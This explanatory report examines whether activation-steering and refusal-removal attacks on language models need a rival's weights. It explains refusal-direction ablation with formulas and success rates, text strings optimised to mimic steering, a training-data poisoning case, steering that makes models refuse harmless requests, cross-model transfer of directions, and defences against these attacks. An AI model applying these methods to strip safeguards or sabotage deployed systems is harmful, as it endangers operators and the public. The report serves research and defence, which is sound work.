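# Whether interpretability and activation-steering attacks need access to a rival's model weights

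## What the question is and what each kind of access allows

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on billions of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. Some companies publish weights for anyone to download, as Google does with its Gemma models and Alibaba with Qwen. These are called open-weight models. Other companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell only the use of the model. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Some of its findings can also be misused. For example, researchers know how to locate the internal signal that makes a model refuse a dangerous request, and therefore how to remove it. Governments and companies that depend on AI therefore have reason to ask whether this published work would help a competitor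 attack a model without having its weights.

One view is that interpretability and steering findings are harmless to a closed rival, because nobody can use them without the weights. This argument appears in the ethics statements of technical papers. *Genesis Steering* (2026) notes, as partial reassurance, that its technique requires white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and internal computations. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) says its method can be used only on open models, or by providers on their own closed models, but warns that it could weaken safeguards. The opposing view is that models resemble one another, so a finding made on an open model carries over to others. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports such transfer for 110 pairs of models, though the study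 had to read the target model's internals to achieve it.

An attacker may need one kind of access to develop an attack and another to use it. The phrase "needs the weights" can refer to either stage, so the two sides are often talking about different things.

### From text to activations to output

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Each vector is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between token positions, and a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both operations add their results to the existing vector, so it is a running sum. Researchers call its value at a given layer and position an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability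 for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Interpretability researchers look for patterns in the activations that correspond to something a human would recognise. The UK's AI Security Institute, in UK AISI's *Interpretability*, a research agenda, lists signs of lying, hidden capabilities and a model's awareness that someone is testing it. A common working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. To find one, a researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts, say harmful and harmless requests, averages the activations of each set at one layer and position, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a steering vector. Applying it takes one line of arithmetic:

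x' = x + αv

Here x is the activation the model computed, v is the steering vector, α is a number that sets the strength, and x' is the activation that the rest of the model receives in place of x. A positive α pushes the model towards the concept, and a negative α pushes it away. For example, if activations had only two numbers, with x = (3, 1) and v = (1, 0), then α = −2 would give a new activation of (1, 1). This reduces whatever the first number represents and leaves everything else unchanged. Every later layer adds to the running sum, so the change carries forward to the output.

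Activation steering takes little compute, but it has to happen inside the machine running the model, usually at each token as the model produces it. A customer using a chat window therefore cannot do it.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines terms for the levels of access given to auditors, the outside experts who check a company's models. The terms apply equally well to attackers. The lowest level is black-box access, which means sending the model text and reading the text it returns. An attacker with this access can try requests by hand, run automated searches that keep whatever works, or reuse an attack developed on another model. Anyone with an account can do these things. But there are far too many possible inputs to cover, and a plain refusal gives almost no hint of what to try next.

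(Military planners have to reckon with less than this. Bastian (2022), in *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a briefing from the US Army Cyber Institute, describes a "hidden box", a system the attacker cannot even query and about which it can only make assumptions.)

Some services also return the probabilities of the output tokens, a form of grey-box access. If rewording a prompt lowers the probability of a refusal from 99 to 90 per cent, the attacker can tell that the change helped, whereas the text alone would have shown the same refusal both times. With enough such queries, the attacker can roughly estimate information that white-box access gives directly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these queries can also leak details of the model's size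 and architecture.

A fine-tuning service gives customers more access, because they can upload examples and have the provider train a variant of the model on them. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. Their taxonomy excludes fine-tuning from grey-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues count training on custom data as grey-box and reserve the white-box label for customers who may also rewrite the training objective. A claim that an attack "needs only grey-box access" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the taxonomy. More important for the present question, the attacker changes only its own variant, and the provider's other customers continue to use the original model.

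Full white-box access lets an attacker read a model's weights and activations. The attacker can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output, and use them to choose inputs instead of searching blindly. It can also study the model's internals, build steering vectors and copy the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a more limited form, "de facto" white-box access, in which an outsider can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot take the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals as highly limited even for independent assessors, who often get black-box access at the developer's discretion. A rival would presumably get no more by asking, so it would have to steal the weights.

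The last level is write access to the running copy, which is the power to change weights or activations on the machine that is answering the rival's users. The auditing taxonomies don't treat this as a separate level; Charnock and colleagues list viewing and changing internal states as a single white-box item. That is sensible for auditors, who can both read and change whatever instance the company provides. But an attacker may have only read access, and a spy who copies a model's weights can edit the copy without affecting the model on the rival's servers.

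### What counts as counter-AI

One reason an attacker might study refusal is to strip the safeguards from a copy of a model it already holds, leaving a capable assistant that refuses nothing. This can be dangerous, for instance if the assistant then helps to write malware, but it doesn't change how any adversary's system behaves. It is therefore misuse of a tool rather than counter-AI in the strict sense, which is action meant to deceive, degrade, subvert or disable an adversary's AI system. Bastian gives a similar list for "adversarial AI" (degrade, deny, deceive, manipulate). Much of the alarm about refusal research concerns this kind of misuse.

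Finding inputs that misdirect a rival's deployed system does count as an attack. One example is a document that would make a rival's intelligence-analysis model overlook something. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* describes such threats as compromising a system "without changing a single line of code."

Altering the rival's running copy also counts as an attack. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, distinguishes sabotage, which degrades what a model can do, from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. An attacker can alter a model without a break-in. IAPS reports that in 2025 a lone researcher planted text in public code repositories that went into the training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and so gave users a way past its safeguards. He did not need the weights or any findings about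 the model's internals.

### Building an attack and applying it

Three questions apply to every case: what access the attacker needs to build the attack, what access the attacker needs to apply it, and what the interpretability research adds over methods that achieve the same result with fewer resources.

The answers to the first two questions can differ widely. Bastian describes a test on face recognition in which the attacker had no information about the deployed system, built a stand-in with a different design and different training data, and used it to create misleading images. Those images substantially degraded the deployed system's performance. The attacker needed full access to the stand-in to build the attack, but only had to show the target a picture to apply it. The phrase "white-box attack" is therefore ambiguous in a threat assessment. A RAND study of attacks on the US Defense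 Department's image classifiers treats white-box attacks as the adversary's best case, which is fair for a stress test but a poor guide to what an adversary without the model can do.

A steering attack in its plain form requires write access to the running model. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, make the most careful case for doubting that an attacker could get the same effect with text. A model accepts only a finite number of prompts, so the activations it can reach without steering are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector moves an activation off its point, and they prove, under standard assumptions about how models are built and trained, that the chance of it landing exactly on another reachable point is zero. They also tried to recover prompts from activations in three small models. The method worked on unsteered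 activations, but on steered ones it failed at the first token for every prompt.

The theorem is sound, but an attacker does not need an exact match. The same proof applies to steering too slight to change a single word of the output, so it cannot settle whether some prompt produces the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work. In one of their experiments, prompts full of worked examples got past the model's refusals even as its activations moved further from the steered ones. They do show that successful steering alone is not evidence that a model is vulnerable to text attacks. Their clearest example is a version of the open model Llama-3-8B that its developers had hardened against internal manipulation. On 572 harmful requests, a simple text attack never succeeded, while steering succeeded 91 per cent of the time. On the ordinary version, both succeeded more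 than 90 per cent of the time.

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) computed the activations that a steering vector would produce just before the model's reply, then searched for a string of text that would produce nearly the same activations. The search needs full access to a model, but the resulting string can be used through an ordinary text box. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, strings optimised for a harmless behaviour, answering in German, succeeded on 87 per cent of 30 prompts, compared with 90 per cent for the steering vector itself.

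Refusal was harder to overcome. By the stricter of two judges, the strings got harmful answers from the same model on 6 of 22 requests, compared with 11 for direct steering. An older text attack, which aims at a chosen opening for the reply and uses no steering vector, succeeded on 3. On a second model, Qwen3-1.7B, the older attack did better than the strings, with 11 successes to 9. The samples are tiny, and Akar built and tested the strings on the same models, so the results don't yet show whether the strings would work on a rival's system. They do show that text can partly reproduce the effect of a steering vector, but so far it isn't clear that interpretability adds much over simpler methods.

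UK AISI lists a similar method, optimising text to suppress a chosen internal signal, among the topics on which it would like to see more work. Using internal findings to develop text attacks is therefore possible, but not well explored.

### An intruder who can already change the running model

An attacker who has broken into the rival's servers and can change activations as the model runs could steer it exactly as researchers do in the laboratory. Control over the program that computes the activations would ordinarily also let the attacker rewrite answers before they reach the user, replace the model, or shut down the service. The break-in makes all of these attacks possible, and only steering draws on interpretability research.

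Steering might add stealth or precision. A vector of a few thousand numbers is far easier to smuggle in than a replacement model, and it doesn't change the stored weights, so a check on those files wouldn't detect it. It could in principle shift one behaviour without affecting the rest, whereas crude tampering with answers might soon look odd to users. Both advantages are uncertain. The vector has to be added somewhere in the serving software, where an inspection could find it, and a replacement model with a hidden trigger, of the kind IAPS describes, can also be hard to detect. As for precision, UK AISI judges that no method of intervening in a model's internals as it runs has yet proved to be a reliable, central technique, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering's effectiveness varies considerably from one behaviour to another.

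The argument is weaker when the intruder has limited powers. A provider might run an internal tool that lets staff or auditors adjust activations but not touch the weights or the outgoing text. An intruder who took over that tool and could reach other users' sessions through it would have a use for a good steering vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* recommends protecting activation interfaces as well as weights, since simple arithmetic on the activations was enough to get past safety training.

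## Removing refusal from an open-weight model

Most current methods for stripping the safeguards from a downloaded model build on experiments by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. In each model, they found a single direction in the activations that controlled refusal. Erasing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

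To find the direction, they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at every layer. They took these at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply, where the model has read the whole request but has not started to answer. As with any steering vector, they took the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which gave one candidate direction for each layer and position. They tested each candidate on 32 more instructions of each kind. Among the candidates that caused refusal when added and barely changed responses to harmless requests when erased, they kept the one whose erasure best suppressed refusal. This selection took about an hour for the largest models.

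The "refusal direction" is named for its effect. Arditi and colleagues caution that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger", with refusal as a consequence.

### Erasing a direction

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation. Erasing a direction works differently, because the amount removed depends on the activation:

x' = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The number r̂ᵀx measures how far the activation x extends along that direction. Multiplying r̂ by this number gives the part of x that lies along r̂, which the formula subtracts. Researchers call this directional ablation.

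Suppose activations had only two numbers, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Then r̂ᵀx = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the part of x along r̂ is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂ because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0. If the activation had started as (0.8, −0.6), the operation would not have changed it. This helps explain why ablation can remove refusal without changing ordinary answers much.

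Arditi and colleagues applied the operation at every layer and every token position, since otherwise a later layer could write the direction back. This requires software that intervenes while the model runs. They also showed that a permanent change to the weights has exactly the same effect. Since an activation is a running sum, it can't have a component along r̂ if neither the token's vector nor any layer's contribution has one. It is therefore enough to edit each matrix of weights that writes into the sum:

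W' = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

In the example, suppose x = (2, 1) is the sum of a token vector (1, 0) and a layer's contribution (1, 1). Removing the r̂ component from each separately gives (0.64, −0.48) and (0.16, −0.12), which add up to (0.8, −0.6), the same result as before. The edited weights are an ordinary model file that anyone can run with standard software and share. Practitioners call this permanent edit "abliteration", and many abliterated models are available on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models.

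### How well it worked

Arditi and colleagues tested the edit on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with an automatic judge. They ran six edited models with and without the default system prompt, which is text that a model's operator places before every conversation. The unedited models ran with their default prompts. The table gives the percentage of requests that the judge found the model had complied with.

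| Model | Unedited | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The system prompt made a large difference to the Llama models but little to the Qwen models. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's does not, but that does not seem to fully explain the gap, because the results did not change significantly when Arditi and colleagues gave Llama's prompt to the edited Qwen models. Llama 2 may respond more strongly to operator instructions, whatever their content.

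Whoever holds the weights controls all the text the model receives and can leave out the system prompt. A customer of a hosted service cannot be sure of doing so, because the operator's software adds text to the customer's message on the operator's servers. Some services let customers write a system prompt, but the operator can still add instructions that the customer never sees. For an attacker with a downloaded copy of Llama-2 7B, the relevant figure is therefore 79.9 per cent. The 22.6 per cent would matter only if the edited model ran with the original operator's system prompt. With that prompt, a text attack that optimises a separate string for each request did better, at 34.5 per cent.

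The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, compared with 79.9 before the edit. But every model scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and Llama-3 70B's score fell by 2.3 points. Some of the test's questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

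Editing a 70-billion-parameter model by ablation cost less than $5 in computing. Fine-tuning could already remove refusal, but unlike ablation, it needs gradient-based training and a set of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues judge that their method makes removing refusal slightly easier but does not substantially change the risk of releasing open models. That seems fair for any attacker who can fine-tune a model, as a state or a large company certainly can.

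### Making a model refuse harmless requests

The reverse experiment is equally relevant, because counter-AI attacks may also aim to disable a rival's system. Arditi and colleagues gave the models 100 harmless instructions while adding the refusal direction to the activations at a single layer, and the models began to refuse. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous.

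An attacker who could do this to a rival's running model would make it useless without shutting it down. Later work suggests that the attacker could also choose the style of the refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. Pushing a model along any of these directions raised the refusal rate in much the same way, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. But some directions produced statements of policy, while others produced requests for missing information or vague deflections. Operators might take longer to recognise sabotage if their model kept asking users to clarify, though nobody appears to have tested this on a live service.

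All of this requires write access to the running copy. As with other forms of steering, an intruder with that access can usually disable the system by cruder means.

### Newer models

The HarmBench figures describe models released in 2023, and developers have since changed their models' design and safety training. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. He applied several kinds of edit to each model, with the same limits on search effort and on how much the edit could change responses to harmless prompts. He then counted how many of 972 harmful requests the edited model still refused.

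Refusal had become harder to remove from some models, but not all. The clearest increase in resistance was in OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. One improved version of directional ablation left OLMo-2-32B refusing 3.6 per cent of the requests, but left its successor, Olmo-3.1-32B, refusing 65.0 per cent. A newer method overcame most of that resistance. Without looking for a direction, it adjusts the weights until harmful requests produce internal outputs resembling those for harmless ones, while keeping the harmless outputs fixed. With this method, Olmo-3.1-32B refused 10.8 per cent of the requests, and the refusal rate of Google's Gemma-4-31B fell from 89.3 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

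Qwen3.8-27B, a model from August 2026, had a refusal rate of 89.9 per cent before editing and 14.0 per cent after Young's best edit. A copy that someone else had edited and published had a refusal rate of only 1.4 per cent, and its average scores on five capability tests were within a point of the original's. Young's figures therefore overstate how much refusal would remain after a determined attacker edited the model.

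They are also noisy. Young ran most of the searches only once. When he repeated the searches for the two smallest models, the refusal rate typically changed by about 9 percentage points, and in one case by 25. An automatic judge classified responses as refusals or not, and no human checked its classifications for the edited models. This makes the comparison between one generation and the next weak, but differences of this size are too small to overturn the finding that refusal can fall from about 90 per cent to a few per cent on recent open models.

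Some of the resistance may be a side effect of architecture. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output after the matrices that the edit changes. Rescaling can change a vector's direction, so an output with no component along r̂ may gain one before it is added to the running sum. The permanent edit is then no longer equivalent to ablation. Young tried a corrected edit, which lowered refusal on all four models with this design. On Gemma-4-31B, it lowered refusal by a further 20 points but also lowered average capability by 21 points.

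### One direction or several

If refusal depended on many separate mechanisms, erasing one direction should leave most of it intact. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this idea by searching for "cones" in which every direction controls refusal. A cone is a set of directions formed by mixing several basic directions in any positive proportions. The search found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. On this evidence, the single direction found in 2024 is one of many that would have worked.

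The 11 directions that Joad and colleagues computed were also distinct. On a scale where 1 means two directions coincide and 0 means they are at right angles, typical pairs in Gemma-2-9B scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Erasing the direction for harmful requests nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined about 30 to 50 per cent of requests in categories such as vague questions and tasks beyond its abilities. Erasing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reduced refusals across all of them.

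These findings matter more for the theory of refusal than for attackers. Someone who wants a model to answer dangerous questions doesn't need to stop it asking for clarification, and the direction for harmful requests is the easy one to find. The attacker also doesn't need the correct theory, because the method that worked best on Olmo-3.1 and Gemma-4 is not based on any assumption about directions. Changing the model's basic design might not help the defender. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found a refusal direction in models without attention, and removing it also made them answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

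### Training a model to resist the edit

A company that publishes weights cannot take them back, so any protection has to be in the weights already. The first serious efforts targeted fine-tuning. One defence, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. Another, SEAM, arranges the weights so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general abilities. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried ablation on both in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. A version of Llama-3.1-8B protected by SEAM gave harmful answers to 1 per cent of HarmBench requests before ablation and 93 per cent after. TAR held up better, with the rate rising from 5 to 26 per cent on BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests.

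Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as a success if any one of them complied, which favours the attacker. But 10 versions chosen in advance, using separate requests, achieved on average 85 per cent of the result for all 96. An attacker with the weights can make and keep as many versions as it likes.

Other researchers have designed defences against ablation. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes fine-tuning that spreads the refusal signal over many tokens. After ablation, models trained this way still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, whereas refusal rates in the ordinary versions fell by 70 to 80 percentage points. The training lowered MMLU scores by 0.5 to 1.3 per cent. Ablation also made the protected models less coherent, and so less useful to an attacker.

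Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, a study from the bank J.P. Morgan, try to hide the signal that the attacker measures. Ablation begins by comparing the activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and it works well when the two groups are far apart along r̂ relative to the spread within each group. The study measures this as:

d = (difference between the two group averages)² ÷ (sum of the two groups' variances)

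If the groups average 10 and 2 along r̂, each with a variance of 4, then d = 64 ÷ 8 = 8. If training moves the averages to 6 and 5 with the same variances, d falls to 1 ÷ 8, and the direction that an attacker computes carries little information. But the model must still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to refuse the right ones, so the training also rewards it for keeping its original refusals and answers. The model therefore has to store the distinction in some form that erasing one direction doesn't destroy.

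Brugere and colleagues compared this defence with six others on eight models of 1 billion to 14 billion weights, using a classifier that scores harmful compliance from 0 to 1. After ordinary ablation, the undefended Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.801 and the defended version scored 0.052. Against an automated tool that searches for the best edit, the scores were 0.847 and 0.171. One rival defence scored 0.041 after ordinary ablation, but only about 54 per cent of the model's replies were well-formed text. Kuo and colleagues' defence cut the score for ordinary ablation to 0.160, but the score against the automated tool was still 0.598.

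The best of these results warrant some caution. The prompts that the attackers used to find the direction largely overlapped with the defence's training data. Brugere and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, or an attacker who searches for a new direction by optimising it on the defended model. They say that the defence makes an attack harder but not impossible. After the defender has chosen a method and released the model, an attacker can wait for the next technique and try it on the same weights.

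Some defences that Young reviews work by deceiving the attacker. One plants a false refusal signal, so the attacker erases the decoy and leaves the real mechanism in place. This cut the success rate of an automated edit on Llama-3-8B from 88.7 to 18 per cent. Another lets the attacker remove refusal but trains the model to give mostly false answers to dangerous questions. An attacker without the expertise to check the answers might not notice.

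### Leaving the knowledge out

All these defences are meant to protect the barrier between the user and what the model knows. Kuo and colleagues argue that any safeguard that suppresses harmful answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in place will remain vulnerable. A developer could instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, such as detailed work on making pathogens more transmissible, so that the model never learns it. Ablation would then uncover much less, because it removes refusals but adds no knowledge.

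Kuo and colleagues did not test a filtered model, so this is an inference from how the edit works. An attacker who already has the missing documents could still fine-tune the model on them or paste them into the prompt. Filtering also suits specialised knowledge better than general skills. For example, a developer who wants a model to find and repair software faults can hardly remove the knowledge that would help someone exploit them.

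### What the attacker gains

Building this attack requires white-box access, and applying it requires write access. With an open-weight model, the attacker has both, but only over its own copy. If a government department runs an open model on its own servers, an attacker can download the same model, find the refusal direction and erase it within a day, but the department's copy will still refuse as before. If the rival's model is closed, the attacker cannot find the refusal direction in it at all. A direction found in another model might carry over to the closed one, or might help in designing a text attack, but each possibility needs separate evidence.

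A hosted service also has protections that editing a downloaded model cannot remove. Brugere and colleagues list input filters, rate limits, monitoring and access that the operator can revoke. These protections work whether or not the attacker understands how the model represents refusal.

The attacker might still use the unguarded copy to help with attacks on the rival's other systems. How useful it is depends on what the model could already do. In Young's main comparison, a separate classifier judged about 75 per cent of the edited models' non-refusing responses to be harmful. He also cites an experiment in which erasing one direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but improved its score on a security task only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.50.

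## Carrying a steering direction from one model to another

Copying a refusal direction directly from one model into another would normally achieve nothing. The two models' activations may differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the fifth number in one model has no particular relation to the fifth number in the other, because each model develops its own internal coordinates during training. Several research groups have therefore tried to translate directions by fitting a map between the two models' activations. If the translation works well enough, an attacker could study an open model and apply the results to a rival's.

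Armstrong and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, on 11 open chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They took a direction from each model and tested it on each of the other 10, which gives 110 ordered pairs.

### Fitting a map between two models

For each pair, they ran the same prompts through both models and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, usually halfway through the layers. This gave a list of matched activations, x from the source and y from the target. They then looked for a linear map that predicts the second from the first:

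y ≈ Wx + b

Here W is a grid of numbers and b is a fixed offset. They chose both by ridge regression, which keeps the prediction errors small and also keeps the numbers in W small:

minimise Σ‖y − (Wx + b)‖² + λ‖W‖²

The sum runs over all the prompts, and λ sets how heavily the method penalises large entries in W. The penalty makes the map less likely to fit noise in the data.

To transfer the refusal direction, they mapped the source model's activations for harmful and harmless requests into the target model's activation space, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The map's offset b cancels in the subtraction, so the result is the source direction multiplied by W, apart from rescaling.

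Suppose the source model has two numbers per activation and the target model has three, and the map turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₂). If the source's average activation is (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones, its refusal direction is the difference, (2, 0). The map sends the two averages to (6, 4, 1) and (2, 2, 1). Their difference, (4, 2, 0), is the carried direction, which has three numbers like the target's activations.

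### How much of the effect carries over

A carried direction is only useful if it changes the target's behaviour about as much as the target's own direction would. Armstrong and colleagues measure this as recovery:

R = (E_carried − E_0) ÷ (E_native − E_0)

In the main refusal experiment, E is the share of 64 harmless requests that the target refuses. E_0 is that share without steering, E_native is the share when steered with the target's own direction, and E_carried is the share when steered with the direction from the source. For example, if a target refuses 2 per cent of harmless requests without steering, 82 per cent with its own direction and 42 per cent with a carried one, then R = (42 − 2) ÷ (82 − 2) = 50 per cent.

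They dropped Mistral-7B as a target because it refused only 9 per cent of harmful requests to begin with, which left 100 pairs. They also tested the opposite effect on 90 pairs by erasing the carried direction and measuring how far refusals of harmful requests fell. The table gives average recovery in per cent.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Making the target refuse harmless requests | Stopping it refusing harmful requests |
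|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems only | 2 | 4 |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54 | 71 |
| Ordinary questions plus 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests | 102 | 82 |
| Ordinary questions plus similar requests from other collections | 88 | 78 |
| Control: random source direction, map from ordinary questions | 0 | 2 |

The first effect required far fewer extra prompts. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests added to the ordinary questions, recovery again averaged 102 per cent, although the worst of 500 runs reached only 44 per cent. The fitting procedure received no labels marking which requests were harmful. Random directions recovered at most about 1 per cent, so disturbing the target in an arbitrary direction doesn't produce the effect.

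In one example, a direction from Qwen2.5-7B was used to steer Llama-3.1-70B, which was asked to name three jobs related to computer programming. When the map between the two models was fitted on ordinary questions, Llama listed the jobs as usual. When the fitting data included harmful and harmless requests, Llama replied that it couldn't help, in the same words as when it was steered with its own direction.

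With those requests in the fitting data, neither model size nor family made much difference. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B, which is about 70 times larger, and average recovery was 102 per cent both within and across families. The extra 2 points come from comparing the carried and native directions at a single steering strength for each target, so they don't show that a carried direction works better than a native one. Over the whole range of strengths, recovery was 95 per cent.

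An attacker who wants a model to answer dangerous questions would care more about the last column of the table, where the evidence is weaker. The rise from 71 to 82 per cent could be noise, since this test had only one run and the uncertainty ranges (53 to 92 and 62 to 102) overlap heavily. The researchers had also estimated the carried direction at only one layer, although a direction is erased at every layer. When they fitted a separate map for each layer, the carried directions recovered 101 per cent of the effect of the targets' own layer-by-layer directions, and the targets refused only 8 to 9 per cent of harmful requests.

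They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". This method can miscount, so they also ran a safety classifier on the replies to harmful requests. It flagged 6 to 8 per cent of the replies as unsafe without steering, 53 per cent after they erased the target model's own direction, and 33 to 54 per cent after they erased directions carried over from another model, depending on the map used.

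### Why the prompts matter so much

A map fitted on arithmetic problems is nearly useless for carrying refusal, and the explanation lies in the ridge penalty. The penalty shrinks the map along any direction in which the source's activations hardly vary during fitting. Along a given direction (strictly, one of the main axes of variation in the data), the map keeps this fraction of whatever it should carry:

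fraction kept = s ÷ (s + λ)

Here s is the total squared variation of the source's activations along that direction. Arithmetic problems contain nothing harmful, so the activations they produce barely vary along the direction that separates harmful from harmless, and the map transfers almost none of that direction.

Suppose λ = 1 and the source's refusal direction, before rescaling, is (3, 4). If the fitting prompts give s = 99 along the first axis and s = 0.25 along the second, the map keeps 99 ÷ 100 = 0.99 of the first part and 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2 of the second. The result is (2.97, 0.8), which points mostly along the first axis instead of the second. The length falls from 5 to 3.08, and Armstrong and colleagues call the ratio of the new length to the old, here 0.62, the coverage score c. Extra prompts that raised s to 99 on the second axis would increase c to 0.99.

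They prove that the error in a carried direction depends on this score, provided the two models' activations really do correspond linearly on the prompts involved. If θ is the angle between the carried direction and the target's own, then on average over the noise:

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

The number κ depends on the pair of models and is at least 1. For refusal, the score c averaged 0.88 with the ordinary questions, and adding harmful and harmless requests raised it to 0.995. If κ is 1, the angle is at most about 28 degrees for a score of 0.88 and about 6 degrees for 0.995. In the experiments, runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent of the refusal effect on average, while runs below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent.

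Whether the fitting data covers a direction depends on the exact kind of text it contains, as another of their experiments showed. They carried over a direction that scores candidate answers to school science questions by how likely they are to be correct. The fitting data already included 600 questions from the same science test, yet the carried direction recovered only 16 per cent of the gain in accuracy. The direction works on a question followed by a proposed answer, but the fitting data contained only questions. Adding suitable examples raised recovery to 88 per cent.

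The coverage score doesn't predict which target models will respond. With the same ordinary questions used for every pair, average recovery of refusal ranged from 12 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B to 81 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, and the score had almost no correlation with these differences. An attacker therefore couldn't tell from its own model alone whether a direction would work in the rival's.

### Do models converge on the same representations?

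Transfer would be less surprising if all capable models came to organise information in the same way. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed this as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Armstrong and colleagues summarise it as the claim that models with different training data and objectives converge towards a shared representation.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose a more specific version in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. They suppose that one large set of features underlies a body of text, and that each model stores a compressed view of it. A linear map plus an offset would then relate any two of these views. They report that steering vectors from small models keep their meaning in larger ones. In one example, a vector from Gemma-2B made Gemma-9B write about dogs. But their hypothesis covers only models that share a tokenizer (the scheme for splitting text into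 tokens) and the same training data, and they tested it within model families. Competing companies usually build their own tokenizers and collect their own data, so the hypothesis often wouldn't cover a rival's model.

Armstrong and colleagues' results across families are stronger than that hypothesis requires, and they found strong similarity even without fitting a map. On a scale from 0 to 1 that compares how two models arrange the same prompts, pairs averaged 0.84 halfway through the layers, and 0.01 when the prompts were mismatched. But a map fitted on one subject predicted activations on other subjects less accurately than guessing the average. They conclude that models agree within the regions a map has covered, a weaker claim than full convergence.

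The evidence from other studies is mixed. Armstrong and colleagues describe three of them:

- Oozeer and colleagues (2025) carried steering vectors for refusal and for removing planted triggers between models of up to 3 billion weights, with maps fitted on data from each task.
- Agarwal (2026) found that steering carried over for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion weights, but worked less well below that size.
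- Syed (2026) mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four families. The mapped direction changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much.

The second result conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' own findings, because their two smallest targets, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion weights, recovered 102 and 97 per cent with suitable fitting prompts. The third is harder to dismiss, because if a random direction has the same effect, the change shows only that the model is easy to disturb. Poor coverage might explain this result, or the behaviour might be less consistent across models than refusal, but Armstrong and colleagues did not repeat the experiment.

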